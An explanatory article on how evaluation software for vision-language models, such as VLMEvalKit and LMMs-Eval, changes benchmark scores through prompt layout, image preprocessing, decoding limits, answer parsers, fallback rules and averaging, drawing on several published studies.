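# How evaluation software changes the benchmark scores of vision-language models

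## How does a model get a score on an image benchmark?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually publish one score per model and benchmark. Software called an evaluation harness feeds the questions to the model, collects its replies and computes the score. Harnesses differ in how they word questions, resize images and interpret replies, and each of these differences can change the score even when the model stays the same.

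### Models, questions and scores

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, describe it. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector converts those features into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the reply. It writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the image, the question and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole reply of L tokens is the product of these steps:

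P(reply | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, question) × … × P(w_L | w₁ … w_{L−1}, image, question)

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The alternative, sampling, draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get a different reply on a second run.

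A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, each with an option label such as A or B, while an open-ended question requires the model to answer in its own words. The usual score for multiple choice is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 55% is five points, although it is a relative gain of 10%.

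### Background: the 2023 dispute over a text benchmark

The concern about evaluation software began with models that read only text. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. One of its tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Users noticed that the language model LLaMA scored far lower there than in its own paper, and Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu found it ahead of another model, Falcon, on the same exam. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all computed an "MMLU score". The largest LLaMA model got 63.6% with the benchmark's original code, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, the EleutherAI software behind the leaderboard. Falcon's largest model got 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%,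 so it led LLaMA only under the leaderboard's software. The prompts differed by a few words, but the scoring differed more. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the four letters, HELM checked whether the model wrote the right letter, and the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Volunteers then fixed the leaderboard by rewriting the EleutherAI version to match the original. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed non-standard prompting by model developers among the reasons MMLU scores were hard to compare.

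### VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval

Images add more steps that two evaluation programs can handle differently, and in the early 2020s most developers of vision-language models wrote their own programs. In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) criticized these private pipelines for differing in data preparation, output processing and metrics. They built a shared harness of the same name, with a design borrowed from EleutherAI's harness. It began with just over 50 tasks. Each task has a short configuration file that names the dataset, the functions that prepare image and text, the generation settings and the scoring functions, so another researcher with the same file and the same version of the code can repeat the setup. Zhang and colleagues thought that people comparing models had to fix one setup, but they did not think any particular setup was best.

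VLMEvalKit serves much the same purpose. It lets a researcher test a model on many benchmarks with a single command, without collecting data and scoring code from dozens of repositories. The report *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which its developers keep updating, now lists more than 450 model configurations and over 330 benchmarks. They publish results on their own OpenVLM Leaderboard. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an outside count of 375 benchmarks for VLMEvalKit and 416 for LMMs-Eval.

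VLMEvalKit's developer guide, *Develop new Benchmark / MLLM*, divides the work between whoever adds a benchmark and whoever adds a model. The first provides a data file, a function `build_prompt` that turns one row of the file into a message of images and text, and a function that scores the replies. The second provides a function that accepts such a message and returns the model's reply. Any model can then run on any benchmark. The model's developer may also write a separate `build_prompt` for the model, which replaces the benchmark's version on those benchmarks where a switch, `use_custom_prompt`, is on.

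VLMEvalKit's project page, *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, disclaims any exact match with the numbers in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. VLMEvalKit scores written replies on every benchmark, although some benchmarks were built around probabilities. By default, it also gives every model the same prompt template, even if a developer prefers another.

### One question, from file to score

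EvalScope is a third toolkit, which can call VLMEvalKit. Its guide *Multimodal Large Model* gives an example row with a photograph of a dog, the question "What animal is this?", the options Dog, Cat, Tiger and Elephant, and the correct answer, A.

The evaluation software first loads the benchmark. VLMEvalKit keeps each benchmark in one table, with a row per question and the image stored either as encoded text or as a file path. The benchmark's creators chose the questions, options and answer key, and the toolkit's developers converted them into the table. Many benchmarks come in several parts, so the person running the test picks which to use, and this changes which questions the model is asked.

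Next the harness inserts the row into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout around each question. VLMEvalKit's default for multiple choice, according to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, produces roughly this:

```
What animal is this?
Options:
A. Dog
B. Cat
C. Tiger
D. Elephant
Please select the correct answer from the options above.
```

The toolkit's author wrote the default prompt, but a benchmark's author can replace it, and the model's developer can override both through the model's own `build_prompt`. LMMs-Eval also allows model-specific wording. Its guide, *Task Configuration*, uses MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning tasks, as an example. Most models are given the question followed by an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase, while Qwen-VL is given the question followed only by "Answer:". A shared template keeps conditions equal but may penalise a model trained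 on a different layout. Custom prompts let each model perform at its best, but they also let its developer adjust part of the test.

The image also goes through preprocessing, which is any resizing, cropping, tiling or re-encoding before the model receives it. For the Qwen-VL series, VLMEvalKit enforces a minimum of about 1.0 million pixels and a maximum of about 12.8 million, while Qwen's official demonstration code uses about 0.2 million and 1.0 million. If the dog photograph measures 800 by 600 pixels, it already fits within Qwen's limits, but VLMEvalKit would enlarge it to about twice the area, which adds pixels but no detail. According to the VLMEvalKit documentation, the larger limits help with some tasks that need high resolution, such as reading documents, but there is "no practical basis for considering this setting". Users who want to match Qwen's official limits can restore them,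 provided they know the setting exists.

The model then generates a reply under settings that control how the software picks tokens and when it stops. The MME file in LMMs-Eval specifies greedy decoding and at most 16 new tokens, which is plenty for "A" but far too little for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The toolkit's author chose these values, but the person running the test can set them for every task in a run with a command-line option described in LMMs-Eval's *User Guide*. Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, but it does not guarantee the same reply on two machines. The LMMs-Eval documentation warns that certain models, including LLaVA, score differently depending on how many questions the software processes at once, and recommends processing one at a time for final results. VLMEvalKit's documentation attributes some mismatches with its own leaderboard to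 different versions of the underlying libraries.

A parser is the code that finds the chosen option in a model's reply, which might be "A", "The answer is A" or "This is a golden retriever". VLMEvalKit, by Duan and colleagues, first tries to match the reply with an option's label or wording, which would succeed on the first two replies and fail on the third. It can then pass the reply to a language model, which picks the option closest in meaning. This happens only if the user has supplied access to such a model, so two people who type the same command can end up with different parsers because only one has an API key.

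Some models don't always answer with a letter even when the prompt asks for one, which makes their replies harder to parse. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) tested small open models on MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts. Its prompt ends with "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly," but one of the models, Pixtral-12B, gave no letter on 489 of 1,670 questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies from three models with a letter parser and with a language model. The two methods disagreed 229 times, all on replies from gpt-5-nano, which sometimes answers in prose.

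When the parser finds no answer, the scoring code needs a fallback, which differs from benchmark to benchmark. Hasan and Lwowski write the parser and fallback as one rule, s(r), which maps a reply r to one of the k options or to ⊥, meaning "no answer", which counts as wrong. The benchmark's author usually publishes a version of this rule, but the toolkit's author may substitute another, and users adjust it as well. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) used VLMEvalKit but adapted the answer extraction to each model's format, and took its baseline scores directly from the OpenVLM Leaderboard. The adaptation is sensible for models that wrap their answers in special tags, but a gap between a new model and a baseline could then come partly from the extraction code.

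The metric turns each extracted answer into a mark. If the rule returns A for the dog question, the model gets 1, and otherwise 0. VLMEvalKit also offers a stricter circular mode, which puts the question to the model four times with the options rotated and gives credit only if all four answers are correct. A model that guesses independently each time would score 25% in the ordinary mode and about 0.4% in the circular one. The benchmark's author normally defines the metric, but here the person running the test can choose between the two modes. Open-ended questions need other metrics, such as text-matching rules or marks from a model grader, which is a language model that judges the reply against a reference answer.

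The last step is averaging, and the method can change the score. MMAD's official code calculates accuracy separately for normal and defective parts and averages the two, while Hasan and Lwowski report plain accuracy over all questions. On an invented test with 900 defective parts and 100 normal ones, a model that gets 80% of the defective parts and 40% of the normal ones right would score 76% by plain accuracy and 60% by the average of the two groups. Leaderboards also average scores across benchmarks. The main OpenVLM ranking puts eight benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes their mean, so the people who run the leaderboard have chosen to give a test of reading text the same weight as a test of university-level knowledge.

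### The score as a function

The whole procedure fits in one expression:

S = F(M, Q, T, P, D, R, A)

M is the model with fixed weights, and Q is the set of questions with their images and correct answers. T is the prompt template, P is the image preprocessing, and D is the decoding, which here includes the length limit and anything else in the software that affects which tokens the model outputs. R is the parser with its fallback, and A is the metric with its averaging. The model's reply to question i is rᵢ = D(M, P(imageᵢ), T(questionᵢ)). For plain accuracy, the score S is the fraction of the n questions for which R(rᵢ) equals the correct answer.

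A harness effect is a change in S that results from a change in any argument except M and Q. Lee and colleagues found that different toolkits can give the same model different scores. Such a difference is a harness effect if both toolkits load the same weights and the same questions. A developer's custom prompt belongs to T, even though VLMEvalKit stores it with the model's code. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller graphics card, as Hasan and Lwowski did with all five of theirs, changes the weights and so belongs to M. Under sampling, S varies from run to run even when no argument changes, so an experimenter has to repeat the runs or decode greedily before attributing a difference to the harness.

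T, P and D act before the model replies, so testing a change in any of them means running the model again. R and A act afterwards, so anyone who has kept the replies can swap parsers or metrics, recompute the score in minutes, and know that the swap caused any difference. But the effects of the arguments depend on one another. Toolkit authors write a template that asks for a certain form of answer and a parser that expects that form, so a new template may lower the score slightly with one parser and a lot with another.

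## How much do the wording and layout of the prompt change the score?

A prompt template sets small details, such as whether the first option begins with "A." or "(a)", and larger ones, such as whether the model may reason before it answers. Replacing "A." with "(a)" doesn't change the task, so any change in the score is purely a harness effect. Letting the model reason changes the task itself, so a different score is unsurprising. Published figures for "prompt sensitivity" can combine both kinds of change.

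### Forty-eight layouts of the same question

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied three parts of the layout. The option labels were capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The delimiter, which sets a label apart from its option, was a colon, a dot, a closing bracket or a pair of brackets. The separator between one option and the next was a line break, a comma or a semicolon. Four label sets, four delimiters and three separators make 48 layouts. Here are two of them:

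```
What animal is this?
(a) Dog
(b) Cat
(c) Tiger
(d) Elephant
```

```
What animal is this?
A. Dog, B. Cat, C. Tiger, D. Elephant
```

The main experiment tested seven open models from 2023 to 2025, whose language models have 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were A-OKVQA, which asks general-knowledge questions about images; MMBench and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which are broader tests; and HRBench-4K and V\*Bench, which use high-resolution images. Rosenthal and colleagues used greedy decoding and ended every prompt with an instruction to reply with the label alone and "no bracket, colon, or dot". The experiment used more than 6.8 million prompts.

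Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. Circular evaluation, which VLMEvalKit offers as a stricter mode, controls for this by rotating the options. For the dog question, moving every option up one place each time makes the answer A, then D, then C, then B, so a model that always replies "A" is right on exactly one of the four prompts. Rosenthal and colleagues rotated the options in the 1,145 questions of A-OKVQA to make 4,580 prompts. They scored each prompt separately and took plain accuracy over all of them, instead of using VLMEvalKit's all-or-nothing scoring.

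### How far the scores moved

On A-OKVQA, the model LLaVA-OneVision (LLaVA-OV) scored 42.40% with the first layout above, which is the benchmark's standard one, and 89.85% with the second. That 47-point difference moved the model from sixth place out of seven to first. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy on A-OKVQA, over all 48 layouts and over the 12 with capital letters.

| Model | All 48 layouts | 12 layouts with capitals |
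|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 77.14–78.65% | 77.49–78.62% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 8.28–79.11% | 72.18–79.11% |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 3.82–91.07% | 89.85–91.07% |
| Phi-3.5 | 69.85–81.07% | 76.92–81.07% |
| Phi-4 | 68.30–83.04% | 82.60–83.04% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 35.76–86.83% | 65.94–86.66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 85.13–88.17% | 86.97–88.17% |

Most of LLaVA-OV's 47-point swing comes from replies that the scoring code could not match to a label. Rosenthal and colleagues used no parser and accepted only exact matches, so if the label was "a", then "(a" and "a." were marked wrong. In the standard layout, only 47.47% of LLaVA-OV's replies were valid labels. About 89% of those were correct, almost the same share as in the other layout. They call such failures a minor factor, but they base this on averages over 12 or 16 layouts, which can hide a large drop in a single layout.

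Results with PriDe, a correction tested in the same study, support the same conclusion. PriDe estimates how strongly a model favours each label regardless of the question, divides that preference out of the label probabilities and picks the label with the highest result, so it does not need a readable reply. With PriDe, LLaVA-OV scored 91.35% on A-OKVQA. LLaVA-1.5 scored 77.12%, compared with 12.29% for its written replies in the standard layout.

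Scores can also change when nearly all replies are readable. With dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OV scored 91.07% when the labels were A to D and 59.85% when they were I to IV, although 99.41% of its replies to the Roman numerals were valid. That change alone moved it from first place to last. This shows a rank reversal more cleanly than the 47-point swing does, but it is less realistic because none of the five benchmarks uses Roman numerals by default. Across the 12 layouts with capital letters, the scores of four of the seven models varied by less than 1.3 points.

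Of the other benchmarks, HRBench-4K had the most stable ranking, but individual scores on it still varied widely. With dots and line breaks in both prompts, LLaVA-OV got 65.00% with capital letters and 34.25% with Roman numerals. On MMBench and V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL stayed first while the models below it changed places. No model kept a fixed rank on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Even on HRBench-4K and V\*Bench, the multiple-choice rankings agreed only moderately with rankings from open-ended versions of the same questions.

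Rosenthal and colleagues estimated the separate effects of the three parts of the layout with a linear mixed model, a regression that allows each pairing of model and benchmark its own average. Compared with a baseline of lowercase letters, a closing bracket and commas between options, capital letters raised the score by about 6 points and numbers by about 5. Replacing the commas with line breaks raised it by 1 point, and using a pair of brackets instead of only a closing one lowered it by 6.

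### How a bracket can hide a label

Brackets around the option letters lower scores partly because of the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before the language model receives it. Its fixed vocabulary includes some sequences of characters as single tokens. If "(A" is one of them, the tokenizer can split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", and the plain token "A" then appears nowhere among the options, even though the requested answer is "A". The model receives "(A" and "A" as separate vocabulary entries, with nothing to show that they share a letter, so it can connect them only if it learned to in training.

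For each model, Rosenthal and colleagues compared accuracy between layouts where the tokenizer fused at least one label and layouts where every label stayed separate. In relative terms, accuracy with fused labels was lower by 43.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6% for LLaVA-OV, 18.3% for Qwen2-VL and 5.0% for Phi-3.5, but higher by 0.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.2% for Phi-4. Gemma-3's tokenizer never fused a label, and its accuracy varied the least of the seven models.

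They then compared the embeddings of fused and plain labels, which are the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.01 for Phi-3.5, 0.03 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.26 for Qwen2-VL and 0.27 for LLaVA-OV, all of which lost accuracy. It was 0.61 for Phi-4, which lost none. These five results fit the idea that a model keeps its accuracy if the fused label resembles the plain one, but Qwen2.5-VL also lost none, with a similarity of only 0.24.

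Fusion cannot be the only cause, because Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OV reacted quite differently despite using the same tokenizer. That tokenizer also turns "(A)" into two tokens, yet LLaVA-OV scored above 90% on A-OKVQA with bracketed capitals, and its score collapsed only with bracketed lowercase letters.

The scoring rule probably made the problem worse. Rosenthal and colleagues limited each model's answer to the number of tokens in the longest label, which was one for LLaVA-OV. A model that copied the single token "(a" from the prompt would have reached the limit and scored zero, though a human reader would accept the answer.

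The bracketed layout matters because MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two widely used benchmarks that span many academic subjects, print their options as "(A)". On A-OKVQA, with line breaks between the options, switching from "A." to "(A)" lowered LLaVA-OV's score by less than half a point and Qwen2-VL's by 7.6 points. With commas between the options, the same switch lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 17.6 points.

### Why some labels work better than others

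Scores still differ between label sets when every label is a single token. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 80.10% with lowercase letters and 74.34% with Roman numerals. Models may do best with the labels they saw most often in training. To test this, Rosenthal and colleagues tried labels that rarely mark options: the names of Greek letters, compass directions, and nouns such as "key" and "desk". They used Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, for which each of these labels is a single token.

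Greek names did nearly as well as ordinary labels. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.69% with them, slightly more than with numbers. Phi-4 scored 70.90%, slightly less than with numbers but almost 9 points more than with Roman numerals. The two models scored only 60.75% and 44.97% with nouns, so a label's familiarity can't be the only thing that affects the score. A noun's own meaning may interfere with its use as a label.

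The explanation they propose involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads mainly copy tokens from the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL on V\*Bench with each label set, always with colons and line breaks. For every head they calculated an attention margin:

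margin = attention to the most attended label − attention to the second most attended label

A large margin means that the head singles out one label. They averaged the margins over all questions and kept the four heads that ranked in the top ten for every standard label set. The summed margin for those four heads was 0.651 for lowercase letters, 0.648 for capitals, 0.620 for Greek names, 0.543 for numbers and 0.499 for Roman numerals. Accuracy on V\*Bench fell in the same order, with a correlation of 0.934. The same heads gave a correlation of 0.930 on A-OKVQA.

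Those correlations are weaker evidence than they sound because they rest on five label sets for V\*Bench and four for A-OKVQA, all in a single model. With four data points, a correlation of 0.93 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the four A-OKVQA accuracies lie within two points of each other. The researchers also measured the heads without altering them, so a large margin could be a sign that the model will answer well rather than the cause.

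### When new wording changes the task

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested a much wider range of changes. Their 61 prompts run from label styles and spelling mistakes to role play, threats and promised rewards. They tested eight open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on three benchmarks. MMStar has 1,500 questions chosen because they require the image, MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions, and MVBench has 4,000 questions about videos. MMStar is the only benchmark they ran on all ten models, and they tested the two proprietary models on just 100 MVBench videos.

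Their scoring was far more forgiving than exact matching. They used a pattern search to find the answer letter in each reply, and GPT-4o mini to interpret the reply when that failed. In a manual check of two models on MMStar, this scoring agreed with a human reading more than 99% of the time.

Three of the 61 prompts differ only in label style: "A.", "(A)" and "Option A:". Switching among them moved no model's MMStar score by more than 3.3 points, and six of the ten models moved by less than one point. Qwen2-VL, which lost 7.6 points with "(A)" on A-OKVQA, went from 56.0% to 56.3% on MMStar. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison is not a direct test, but the result is what one would expect if the parser matters. In the A-OKVQA layout with "(A)" and line breaks, about 86% of Qwen2-VL's valid replies were correct, almost the same as with dots. With capital letters and a tolerant parser,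 the evidence that a benchmark is unreliable is much weaker than the 47-point swing suggests.

Instructions about how to reply had larger effects. GPT-4o scored 52.7% on MMMU-Pro when told to respond only with the letter, and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line, which left room to reason first. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 10 points from the same change. These gains reflect the value of reasoning rather than sensitivity to trivial phrasing, but they are still harness effects, and a toolkit that asks for only the letter can greatly understate what a model can do.

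Some prompts changed the task itself. With an instruction to act as a careless student who misreads questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 58.3% to 18.3% on MMMU-Pro, which shows that it followed the instruction. Another prompt added options such as "Not sure". The open model Molmo-7B often chose them, and its MMStar score dropped from 55.9% to 34.1%. The smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, sometimes copied the placeholder "$LETTER" from the instruction instead of giving a letter, which left no answer for a parser to recover. GPT-4o refused more questions when the prompt contained a dollar sign. Ismithdeen and colleagues removed the sign from GPT-4o's prompts and left refusals out of its accuracy.

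They conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing than open ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because they worded many prompts differently for the two groups. For example, their step-by-step prompts told the open models to reason step by step but respond only with the letter, while the proprietary models could put the letter on the last line. The contradictory instructions could explain why step-by-step prompts did not help the open models. But one prompt gave every model the last-line instruction, and the open models mostly gained nothing from it either. InternVL2.5-38B scored 57.7% on MMMU-Pro with that prompt and 59.5% when asked for the letter alone.

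### Rewording with and without a new answer

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate rewording from changes of meaning. It tested 22 open models from seven families on seven datasets, with 11 variations of the text or the image. In six of the datasets, the model has to compare two images. For example, "Which animal has longer fur?" can become "Which fur is longer?", which keeps the answer, or "Which animal has shorter fur?", which reverses it. The language model LLaMA3-70B wrote the new versions.

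A reversed question can have more correct answers than the original, which makes guessing easier. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rescaled accuracy against chance. For a score s at or above the chance score c, the calibrated score is:

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Chance performance gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On a four-option test, where c is 0.25, a raw accuracy of 62% becomes roughly 0.49.

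The average calibrated accuracy on the original questions was 0.49. Rewriting the questions as instructions lowered it to 0.46, shortening them to 0.45, and lengthening them to 0.42. Changing the meaning mostly lowered it further, to 0.39 with "not" inserted, 0.36 with "more" and "less" swapped, and 0.24 with antonyms. Only the changes that kept the meaning resemble the differences between two toolkits' wordings of the same question. A reversed question has a new correct answer, so it belongs to Q in the expression for the score, and failure on it is evidence about the model's grasp of language.

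The harmless rewordings therefore lowered the score by at most 0.07 on this scale, which is 3.5 ordinary percentage points on a two-option test. Changes to the image that kept the answer had effects of similar size. The scores were 0.46 after blurring, 0.44 after rotation and 0.39 after brightening.

But a small change in the average score can hide many changed answers, because new errors and new successes cancel out. Schmalfuss and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer before and after a harmless rewording. For the longer wording, calibrated consistency was 0.63. On a two-option test, that would mean nearly one answer in five changed.

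### Are larger and newer models steadier?

Rosenthal and colleagues revised their paper after its first release in November 2025, and the revised version includes larger and proprietary models. These are the results over the 48 layouts of V\*Bench:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.65% | 81.71% | 9.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.85% | 81.54% | 2.69 |
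| Gemma-3-4B | 32.31% | 36.25% | 3.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.78% | 47.65% | 5.87 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.21% | 61.41% | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.61% | 71.81% | 4.20 |

In the Qwen family, the 32B model was much steadier than the 7B model, though the 7B model still scored higher in 7 of the 48 layouts. In the Gemma family, the smaller model was steadier, which Rosenthal and colleagues take as evidence that size does not guarantee stability. The Gemma comparison is weak evidence, however, because Gemma-3-4B scored barely above chance on V\*Bench and so had little accuracy to lose. Random guessing gives an average of one correct answer per question over a full rotation, which on V\*Bench means about 192 correct answers in 596 prompts, or 32%.

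Schmalfuss and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size within model families. Calibrated consistency, averaged over all their variations, rose from 0.31 for the 1B version of InternVL2 to 0.71 for the 40B version. Size was a poor predictor of reliability across families, and InternVL2-2B was about as reliable as LLaVA-1.5 13B. Families with more and better-curated training data tended to do better, but the developers of several models had not published enough about their data to confirm this.

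Layout still affected the scores of the two GPT-5.2 models, which are newer and proprietary, but their ranges were modest. GPT-5.2-mini's range of 4.2 points amounts to 25 of the 596 prompts, and it compares the best and worst of 48 layouts, so two layouts picked in advance would usually differ by less. GPT-5.2-mini also scored higher than GPT-5.2-nano in every layout. Both models are small versions, so they are a poor guide to how much layout would change the scores of the strongest current models.

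### Can a tester choose a good layout in advance?

One remedy is to try every layout on a small benchmark, then use each model's best one on all the other benchmarks. Rosenthal and colleagues tried this with HRBench-4K as the small benchmark. Scores on A-OKVQA rose by an average of 22.28 points over the standard layout, but nearly all of that gain came from the three models whose replies in the standard layout were often unreadable: LLaVA-1.5 (+65.17), LLaVA-OV (+48.21) and Qwen2-VL (+40.96). The average change was +0.68 points on MMBench, −0.01 on MME-RealWorld-Lite and −0.98 on V\*Bench.

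Choosing the layout on V\*Bench gave much the same result, and LLaVA-1.5 then lost more than 3 points on each of the three benchmarks other than A-OKVQA. A trial run can detect a layout that a model cannot handle, but it does not find one that is best on every benchmark. Choosing layouts this way also gives each model its own prompt, which brings back the problem of custom templates.

Rosenthal and colleagues also described the design choices to each model and asked which layout would suit it best. Six of the seven chose capitals and line breaks, and their choices had average ranks between 5.4 and 14.4 out of 48. Phi-4 chose numbers, dots and commas, which had an average rank of 34. The six models may have chosen well because capitals and line breaks are the most common conventions, rather than through any insight into their own workings.

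A tester could avoid choosing a layout by averaging over all 48, as Rosenthal and colleagues did to get a reference ranking. They do not recommend this for routine use, because it requires 48 times as many runs. Averaging also gives layouts with Roman numerals as much weight as those with capital letters. LLaVA-OV had the highest score on A-OKVQA in all 12 layouts with capitals, but came third in the average.

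## How does the software decide which answer the model gave?

MMAD, the benchmark about industrial defects, includes questions on whether a part is defective. In an example from Hasan and Lwowski, the options are "Yes" and "No", and the model replies, "The object is a nail." A person would say that the model hasn't answered. MMAD's official code counts the reply as "Yes" and marks it correct. An abstention rule would mark it wrong. A random guess would be right half the time. Likelihood scoring, which doesn't use the reply, would return whichever option the model gives the higher probability.

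MMAD's code arrives at "Yes" by comparing strings of characters. It calls a function from Python's standard library that calculates

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters that match in the same order and T is the total number of characters in both strings. The reply has 21 characters. It contains an "e" and, later, an "s", so "Yes" gets 4/24, or 0.17. "No" gets 2/23, or 0.09, because only the "o" matches: the function treats a capital N and a small n as different characters. Python's default is to reject any similarity below 0.6, but MMAD's code sets the threshold to zero, so the better of two very poor matches becomes the model's answer.

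### Eight benchmarks and their fallbacks

The scoring rule s(r) introduced earlier consists of a parser p and a fallback f:

s(r) = p(r) if the parser finds an option, and f(r) if it doesn't

Some researchers don't allow the fallback to return ⊥ ("no answer"). Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, define extraction as a function from the model's output to one of the candidate answers, so every reply counts as one of those answers. They describe picking an option at random as the usual fallback in multiple-choice evaluation.

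Hasan and Lwowski read the released scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks to find out how each handles an unreadable reply, meaning one in which that benchmark's parser finds no option. A person might still understand such a reply.

| Benchmark | Subject | What the code does with an unreadable reply |
|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Industrial defects | Picks the most similar option |
| OmniMedVQA | Medical images | Picks the most similar option |
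| PMC-VQA | Medical images | Picks the most similar option |
| MMMU | University subjects | Picks an option at random |
| ScienceQA | School science | Picks an option at random |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | Answers "yes" |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | Picks the most similar option, after a language model has tried to extract an answer |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | Marks the reply wrong |

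None of the eight papers reports how much accuracy its fallback adds. Using a shared toolkit doesn't remove the problem, because VLMEvalKit also picks a random option if its attempts to extract an answer fail.

Some researchers drop unreadable replies instead. The code for *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for visual agents, skips them and records the questions as unevaluated. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of whether models use the image at all, also excludes them when calculating accuracy, on the grounds that counting them as errors would confuse a fault in text generation with a failure to use the image. In that study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept repeating one meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE questions.

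That is sensible for the study's purpose, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's figure is based on at most 167 questions, while the LLaVA models produced no such output and kept all or nearly all of the 500. A model with 167 readable answers, 80% of them correct, would score 80% if the other 333 questions were dropped and about 27% if they were counted as wrong.

### One set of replies, scored twice

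To isolate the effect of the fallback, Hasan and Lwowski generated each model's replies once, with greedy decoding, and stored them. They scored the stored replies with the scoring function from a fixed version of each benchmark's official code, then scored them again with the same parser but an abstention rule in place of the fallback.

They tested five open models, all small enough to run on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The table shows how many percentage points each benchmark's fallback added compared with abstention. The brackets show the non-compliance rate, which is the share of replies that reached the fallback.

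| Benchmark | Pixtral-12B | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | 21.2 (29%) | 22.0 (37%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| MMMU | 2.7 (16%) | 8.7 (21%) | 4.7 (17%) | 0.7 (4%) | 4.0 (27%) |
| OmniMedVQA | 8.3 (39%) | 1.8 (6%) | 1.0 (1%) | 1.3 (1.5%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| PMC-VQA | 9.7 (61%) | 2.0 (12%) | 0.2 (1%) | 0.0 (0%) | 1.5 (4%) |
| POPE | 2.5 (5%) | 0.3 (0.3%) | 0.3 (0.3%) | 0.0 (0%) | 1.7 (5%) |
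| MathVision | 0.0 (69%) | 0.0 (54%) | 0.0 (61%) | 0.0 (56%) | 0.0 (61%) |

The effects were largest on MMAD. *MMAD* describes a full benchmark of 39,672 questions about 8,366 industrial images, and Hasan and Lwowski used 1,670 two-option questions from it. Closest-option matching raised Pixtral's score from 44.4% to 65.6% and Llama's from 52.2% to 74.1%. The choice of fallback made no difference to the other three models because they gave readable letters, so testing MMAD's code on only those three would not have revealed the problem.

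Pixtral and Llama were describing the picture or answering in words, and the limit of 16 new tokens per reply accounted for little of their non-compliance. When Hasan and Lwowski raised the limit to 64, the non-compliance rate fell only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral and from 37% to 33% for Llama. The fallback still added 18.3 and 17.1 points, respectively.

### How a fallback adds points

The points that a fallback adds are a simple product:

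points added = u × c

Here u is the non-compliance rate and c is the share of the fallback's verdicts that match the answer key. Pixtral gave 489 unreadable replies to MMAD's 1,670 questions, so u is 29.3%. A gain of 21.2 points is 354 questions, so the code marked 354 of those 489 replies correct, and c is about 72%. For Llama, u is 37% and c is about 59%.

A coin toss would have given a c of 50%. Closest-option matching did better because, as Hasan and Lwowski explain, it concentrates on one option, which on MMAD is the correct answer more often. When a reply is much longer than the options, most of an option's letters match somewhere in it, and the similarity formula then favours the longer option. "Yes" has one more letter than "No", so a sentence describing a nail, a cable or a bottle will usually count as "Yes".

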